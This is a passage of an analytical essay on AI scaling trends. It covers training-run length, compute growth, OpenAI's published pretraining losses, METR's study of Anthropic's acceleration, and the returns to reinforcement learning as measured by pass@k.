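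Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On this trend they would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from four times a year to 2.9 times. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but they would need larger budgets.

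### How much compute the largest models have used

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, half the compute of Llama 3.1 405B a year later. Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest pretraining runs of 2026 is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is growth of about 3.2 times a year from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 2024, somewhat below the old trend, but the estimate is far too rough to establish a slowdown. There seem to be no published estimates for the closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

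The amount of hardware in use can't fill this gap, because most of it does other work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each use about a third of AI's electricity. Developers could therefore enlarge their biggest runs for a while by taking chips from other uses. That would mean sacrificing some of that other work, though, because demand for the models' output is growing faster than the supply of chips to produce it.

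### Doing more with the same compute

If a better training method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, developers can get three times as much effective compute from the same chips, power and training time. This improvement in algorithmic efficiency can come from the design of the model, the training procedure or the data, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes all three. Estimates of the rate of improvement range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. The nine-month limit on training runs is based on an estimate at the low end of that range, 3 times a year with an interval of 2 to 6.

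The highest estimates measure how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier frontier model's test scores. These followers can copy methods that others have shown to work and train on text generated by the earlier model. The first model to reach a given score may also have used far more compute than it needed. A sixtyfold reduction for followers therefore doesn't mean that the leader could train its next model with a sixtieth of the compute. If the leader could, the calculation above would put the best length of a training run at under three months, but developers have been making their runs longer.

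Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han found a 12.0-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes between 2019 and 2025. Together, these multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is probably too low for frontier training, because small runs miss advances that matter mainly at large scale. An estimate based on test scores may also show faster progress than one based on loss, because data filters can raise scores without improving prediction.

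The computer scientist Sara Hooker sees these gains as evidence against relying on scale. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She presents such cases as a systematic trend. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) cites her essay for the point that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not how well a model will do at real tasks.

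Even the most capable models shrank for a time. In December 2024, Erdil estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that leading models were roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion parameters.

Like Qwen3-8B, though, Llama-3 8B has few parameters but took a lot of compute to train. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the compute used for GPT-3, a model about as large as BLOOM. The comparison with Falcon is better evidence for Hooker. If Falcon was trained on anything like the compute-optimal 3.6 trillion tokens, it used about five times the compute of Llama-3 8B and still did worse. This shows that a newer method can beat an older one with less compute, but the newer method can still benefit from more. Meta's larger models, trained with the same methods as Llama-3 8B, were better than it.

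Greater efficiency generally makes additional compute more valuable, because the same chips can then produce a better model. Hooker is right that compute alone is a poor predictor across generations, and a developer with better methods can beat a rival with more compute. But if two developers use the same methods, the one with more compute should still get the lower loss.

With the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute. If efficiency gains count as extra compute, the time needed depends on the product of the two growth rates:

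| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 2.6 |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 3.7 |
| None | 3 times | 3.5 |
| None | 1.9 times | 6.1 |

The rows with 1.5 times growth correspond roughly to the slowdown forecast for after 2028. Loss would then fall about half as fast as with compute growing fourfold, and it would keep falling even if compute stopped growing. The last two rows are probably optimistic, though, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which already use about a third of AI's power. A developer short of chips would have to run fewer or smaller experiments, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

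## Loss and ability at the frontier since 2022

Forecasts of this kind assume that the largest models still follow the curve fitted to smaller ones. In November 2024, several news reports suggested that they no longer did. Outsiders could not check, because the leading developers kept their pretraining losses secret until OpenAI published its own in November 2026.

### The plateau reports of 2024

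Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said in the interview, which Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quoted. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that major developers had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to beat GPT-4.

The Information reported similar trouble with Orion, the model OpenAI was developing as its next flagship. In May, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff he expected it to be significantly better than the last one. When training finished, some employees who had used Orion said it was an improvement, but far smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding, and it might cost more to run. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality data, and said the synthetic data used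 to fill the gap made Orion too similar to older models.

Sutskever had by then left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had much less money than its competitors. As Obsolete points out, it was in his interest to promote the idea that scale no longer decided which company led. He may still have been right, but none of the reports gave a loss or an amount of compute, so nobody could tell a failure of the scaling law from a model that users didn't like much.

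OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer, and Epoch AI found that it had probably used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.

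By You's estimate, such a run would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its chips for three months while customers and researchers competed for the rest. Making models a hundred times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about the returns to larger pretraining runs, since OpenAI did not attempt one. GPT-4.5 is a better test, and its loss became public in 2026.

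### OpenAI's loss series

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The company had tested them all on the same text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, held out of training. The table gives the losses that OpenAI singled out, together with the typical (geometric mean) probability that each implies for the correct next token:

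| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model that OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Solving problems that mathematicians had left open |

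GPT-4.5 was the exception to the long pause between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In the data points that thezvi compiled from OpenAI's graph, it scores about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. GPT-4.5 was therefore better at predicting text than GPT-4 or GPT-5.2, even though it disappointed its users in 2025.

Gwern Branwen had listed several things that the 2024 rumours might mean, and the published losses support one of them, that the loss fell but the model was not as useful as people had hoped. OpenAI has not published the loss it forecast for GPT-4.5, so the loss could still have been higher than the scaling law predicted. The published losses do rule out the simplest version of the plateau claim, that a bigger training run no longer produced a better predictor.

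The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) gives slopes of 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as steep.

The factor of seven depends heavily on the flat years before it. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to less than 0.1 between GPT-3.5 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08 of that. The first line spreads this early drop over more than three years. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to a loss of 0.76 in 2026, the average fall was about 0.06 a year, so the rate since February is less than three times the average for the whole period. The recent rate also covers less than a year and only a few models. A fast fall, a long pause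 interrupted by GPT-4.5 and another fast fall would describe the series at least as well as a slow trend that suddenly accelerated.

OpenAI attributes a smaller part of the recent acceleration to automated research, but says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

Two other developers have since published losses. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission, and measured a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how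 strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Whether the fall is real

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and developers now train their models on more code than they used to. A model trained on a larger share of code will predict code better, even if it predicts nothing else better. Raschka, who reads the graph as evidence that pretraining has not levelled off, also mentions finding the right share of code in the training mix as a possible source of gains.

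The best available check comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which measured the losses of open base models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his results changed little depending on which set he used. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have seen it or benefited from knowing more recent software. Ivanov concludes that Ord's objection doesn't matter much.

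This is reassuring but not decisive, because Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and over such a range a better model will usually predict every kind of text better, whatever its training mix. OpenAI's recent models are presumably much closer to one another in quality, so a shift towards code could explain more of the difference between them. Results for the same models on ordinary prose would show whether it does, and OpenAI could easily publish them.

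Microsoft's model reached 0.819 on the same test, which is some evidence against the narrower concern that OpenAI's models do well because their training data contains code similar to the company's own. However, Microsoft has had unusual access to OpenAI's work, including this test set, and one model isn't enough to confirm the timing of a trend.

A change of tokenizer may also distort the graph. OpenAI switched to a vocabulary about twice as large with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, so the same total loss gives a higher loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, newer models would therefore look worse than they were. This could have hidden some progress during the pause after GPT-4,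 but it could not have produced the fall in 2026.

Suleyman suggests that developers with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

At four bytes per token, Microsoft's 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. His comparison with OpenAI didn't need the conversion because the two companies use the same tokenizer.

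OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. Suppose the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2. The average over 10,000 independent tokens would then have a standard error of 0.02, while the loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. Tokens in a codebase are not independent, since the same names and patterns recur, so the real error would be larger. But every model was tested on the same tokens, which removes much of the noise from comparisons between them. Chance could easily reorder two neighbouring models on the graph, but it is unlikely to explain the overall decline.

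### The missing floor and the missing compute

The loss fell by about 16% between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. What matters is how much of the reducible loss disappeared, and that depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which the company doesn't know. The table tries three values. Its last column applies the exponent on compute from the refitted Chinchilla formula, 0.178, to estimate how much more compute would have produced the same improvement with unchanged methods:

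| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Reducible loss, model at 0.76 | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 1,100 times |

These figures are rough because the exponent comes from DeepMind's training text, not OpenAI's code, but they show that the same published losses could mean a modest gain or an enormous one. OpenAI expects later models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so it presumably thinks the floor is lower.

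The graph also has time on its horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which matters more for the resource argument. Loss can fall faster each year despite diminishing returns if the developer is increasing its compute even faster. With the compute for each model, anyone could check whether the models of 2026 lie on, above or below the curve predicted from earlier ones. The series shows that OpenAI found a way to lower the loss again after a long pause, but not how much compute each further reduction took.

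### Sudden abilities

Pachocki argues that the loss is worth tracking because new abilities keep appearing as it falls. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. Researchers call such abilities emergent when weaker models seem to lack them altogether. OpenAI says the pattern extends to mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results started once it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76.

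Researchers dispute whether abilities really arrive suddenly, because the way a test is scored can create a jump. For example, a problem might have 20 steps and be marked correct only if every step is right. Assuming for simplicity that the steps succeed independently, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Steady improvement on individual steps would therefore look like an almost sudden gain in ability on a graph of solved problems.

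Sceptics of emergence can therefore explain many jumps without assuming an abrupt change inside the model. But the jump still matters to a mathematician who needs a complete proof, and it is hard to forecast even if the steps are known to improve smoothly. A forecaster would need to know how many steps a problem takes and how accurate a future model will be at each, and the loss gives neither. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

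OpenAI forecasts further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't say what they will be. At the rate METR measured, a model at 0.76 would have successors in that range within about six months. Unless someone names the abilities beforehand, almost any impressive result could count as a success for the forecast, making it a weak test of the link between loss and ability.

The link between loss and ability is looser than Pachocki's list suggests. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 but could do far more. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, though only GPT-5.5 belongs to the generation that developers trained to reason at length. The model that solved open problems may also have had better post-training or more time to think than its predecessors. As thezvi notes, nearly everything about these models improves over time, so a correlation between loss and mathematical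 results can't show that one caused the other.

Small reductions in loss may still matter a great deal if models learn the rarest skills last, as the quantization model proposes.

### How much ability improves at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of improvement. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts this score from two things, the loss of the base model and the release date of the finished model:

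index score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c measures how fast scores rise among models whose base models predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models' scores rose 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

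If these results carried over to the leading closed models, ability would keep rising at about half its present speed even if pretraining stopped improving. Ivanov likewise concluded that OpenAI's proposal for developers to agree on a minimum loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because developers could still improve models through better post-training and longer reasoning.

He is unsure that the results carry over, and the sample of nineteen models is small. Developers of open models can train on answers from stronger closed models, which would raise the open models' scores at a given loss, but the leading companies have no stronger models to train on. Reinforcement learning was also new during the 18 months he studied, and developers were expanding it rapidly. The rate might fall as that expansion slows, or it might rise if developers moved people and chips from pretraining to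 post-training.

The estimate does weaken the resource argument, though, because the argument leaves out gains that don't come from lower pretraining loss, and by this estimate those make up about half of recent progress. Even if a shortage of text or chips stopped pretraining loss from falling, ability would not level off until those other gains also stopped, for some other reason.

### What the capability index shows

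OpenAI's models kept rising quickly on the index during the pause. On Epoch AI's table of record holders, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, a gain of 8 points in eight months when new OpenAI models brought little improvement in loss. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the record rose from 150.0 to 158.6, or about 15 points a year. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 points a year for the overall frontier trend.

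Progress on the index sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. The causes are hard to separate because developers also began letting models use much more computation per answer within the same few months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures for acceleration and found none in one of them, an index built from WeirdML V2. In this benchmark, a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the index best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight restrictions. If so, the faster progress elsewhere partly reflects what developers chose to train for and does not imply an equal gain in every kind of ability.

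The size of a gain on the index is also hard to interpret. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals, so a step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. The post also warns that acceleration on two measures may not be independent evidence, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind and similar benchmarks feed into both measures. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in the skills needed for AI research but say that those skills are getting harder to measure.

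The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy. He relies mostly on OpenAI's records of how its researchers use AI. In those records, the length of task that models complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

The same records also show progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. Naam makes a good case that benchmark trends exaggerate how much work models can take over. But his evidence concerns how fast ability is rising, and a success rate that doubles in seven months is evidence against a plateau.

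### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination of a frontier developer supports the same conclusion, with the important reservation that the public can check only some of it. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and measures of training efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 key staff.

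Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR found that the company's models' scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

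METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute was growing no faster than before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate of that share as about 80%. Staff said that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom makes important contributions by itself. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

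METR, which had seen the internal figures, also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on better algorithms, compute for training, compute for experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. This conclusion is tentative. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's admission that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Most of the limits on text, power and money would also take effect after the 12 months METR considered.

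Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and its team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for this result.

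The scores that METR did publish allow other readings. Its new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit quite well with a single large jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Using only the public models, one could even argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison years. The estimated 1.9-fold speedup could therefore be too high. None of these readings implies that Anthropic's progress has slowed.

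### The AI100 report

In the same month, a panel of academics and industry researchers judged scaling much less favourably. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, has a panel of experts assess the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI's losses. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, whose members included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker, who had criticised scaling by pointing to small models that outperform large ones.

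In the *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds it is reaching its limits. New high-quality data is running short, and the compute for frontier models is too expensive. The panel expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

Part of this fits the developers' evidence well. In Ivanov's regression, improvements outside pretraining play a large role, and METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in compute. The panel's view of data is harder to reconcile with what followed. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, and METR saw no sign that data would hold Anthropic back within a year. High-quality human text may well be scarce, as estimates of the stock suggest, but the leading developers seem to have found ways around the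 shortage so far.

The panel's strongest argument is about cost. Constantin reports the panel's finding that the economic effects of AI appear in neither national statistics nor companies' returns, and quotes its summary: "AI is not yet paying its way." Lower losses and higher benchmark scores do not refute this, because a developer whose scaling law holds exactly as forecast can still run out of investors willing to pay for the next increase in scale.

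## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most gains that don't come from lower pretraining loss come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason longer before they answer. Both methods need compute but no new human text, so the resource argument depends on how much compute each further gain takes.

### Learning from checked answers

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Each attempt could use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. A program checked only the final answer, comparing it with the known one. For programming problems, it ran the code against a set of tests.

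The training program then compared the attempts at each problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The program makes every token of the right attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. It has no information about which steps were good, so a useless step in a successful attempt gets the same boost as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, the boosts to useless steps mostly cancel out, because such steps also appear in failed attempts, where the program makes them less probable.

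The model writes all the reasoning it learns from, and it can return to the same problem many times because its attempts differ. The developer has to supply a verifier and problems of suitable difficulty. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, and Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any that it solved at least 90% of the time. As a model improves, its developer has to find harder problems that a program can still mark.

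### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries very little information. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), k attempts at a problem give at most k bits. An attempt yields a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, each attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every attempt fails, as expected.

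In the setup above, a model may write 14,000 tokens to receive one bit of information. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, the same number of tokens in pretraining carries about 40,000 bits. Most of that is irreducible unpredictability, but about 3,000 bits are reducible. An agent that works through a million tokens before its result comes in receives at most one bit. Toby Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

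Counting bits understates the value of reinforcement learning, because the bits are not equally useful. A model trained to predict a page of text has to learn its names, phrasing and formatting along with any reasoning, while a test result depends only on whether the attempt worked. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* describes the reinforcement learning signal as sparse but cleanly separated from noise.

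### An S-curve with a low ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how success grows with training. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the share of successful attempts on problems kept out of training, R₀ is its starting value and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is.

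Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first half of the run gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70 and closely predicted the second half. At these values, twice the midpoint compute gives 76% of the possible gain, four times gives 91%, and ten times gives 98%. Near the top, halving the remaining distance takes only 1.5 times the compute, whereas halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes about 49 times. But by this fit, the model would never get more than about 65% of its attempts right, however long it trained on those problems with that method.

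More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches, a different update formula and a higher limit on answer length also raised it, although long answers slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the latter's reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to rescale the scores, mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. The gains overlapped, since undoing any single change in the final recipe hardly lowered the ceiling.

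Short training runs may not show whether a ceiling exists. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. When the runs continued to 350 steps, the one on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. The paper also cites Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, in which training scores rose with the logarithm of the number of steps.

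The returns also depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes small models trained on human chess games and then, with reinforcement learning, on puzzles. Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better at equal reinforcement learning compute, and those pretrained on more games also improved faster. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. It therefore makes sense to shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning as budgets grow, but a weak base model limits the gains.

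### Ord's estimates and the replies

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns for the models people use. He started with two graphs that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. On an S-curve, the second rise covers half the distance of the first, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% by training would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later graph for o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, since the score rose from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000 times.

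Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggested that 1,000 times as much computation per answer would match that step. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so it would have to increase a millionfold. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it rests on several rough ratios multiplied together.

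Ord attributes the large gains from reinforcement learning, despite its poor returns, to the very small amount of compute it used at first. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%, but when it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached parity with pretraining in July 2025. Ord expected developers to manage another factor of 10 or 100 before they ran out of gains that required relatively little compute.

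Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra computation per answer often buys more than extra reinforcement learning, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because it comes from a few points on graphs with little information about the underlying compute. The training methods of 2024 were also immature. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. Epoch AI adds that training can let a model do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of computation.

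Ord's link between poor scaling and scarce information also has a gap. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times the compute of pretraining at every stage, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic scale. The slope would be shallower only if the information gained per unit of compute fell as training went on. That could happen as attempts grow longer, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole difference in slope.

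Ord's argument that returns are logarithmic is better supported than his exact ratios. Models' abilities rose steeply through 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling at the same time, so the rise doesn't refute his argument.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it might make the model find more reliably what it already found now and then. To distinguish the two, researchers let a model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call the result pass@k. With a chance of success p on each independent attempt, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A made-up test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@128:

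| | Problem A, success per attempt | Problem B, success per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning for 25 hard problems it had solved, they found at least one sound attempt for 24 of them. They concluded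 that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Cheng and colleagues found that training usually lowered pass@1,024 in mathematics. But on BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On a set of programming problems, adding some code to the training reversed the direction of the change.

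They also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k for a given k, so a higher score at 1,024 attempts does not prove that a model has learned something new.

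Experiments with artificial tasks give a cleaner test, because the researchers control what the model has seen. Yuan and colleagues, as summarised in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), taught a model separate functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)), which the model then learned through reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations when the model already had the component skills. When it lacked them, the model from before reinforcement learning matched the trained one within 32 attempts, so the training had only made existing solutions more frequent.

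*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts part of this. Its models learned to chain three to five problems if they had already seen chains of two, but those that knew only the individual problems did not improve. Skills that are missing altogether seem even harder to learn. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on basic skills transferred only weakly to tasks that needed an extra operation the model had never learned.

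In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave their models a teacher's worked solutions to just 20 problems at or beyond the edge of the models' ability, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The boundary that Yue and colleagues found can therefore move, but because the new solutions came from the teacher, this result does not show that models can discover them alone.

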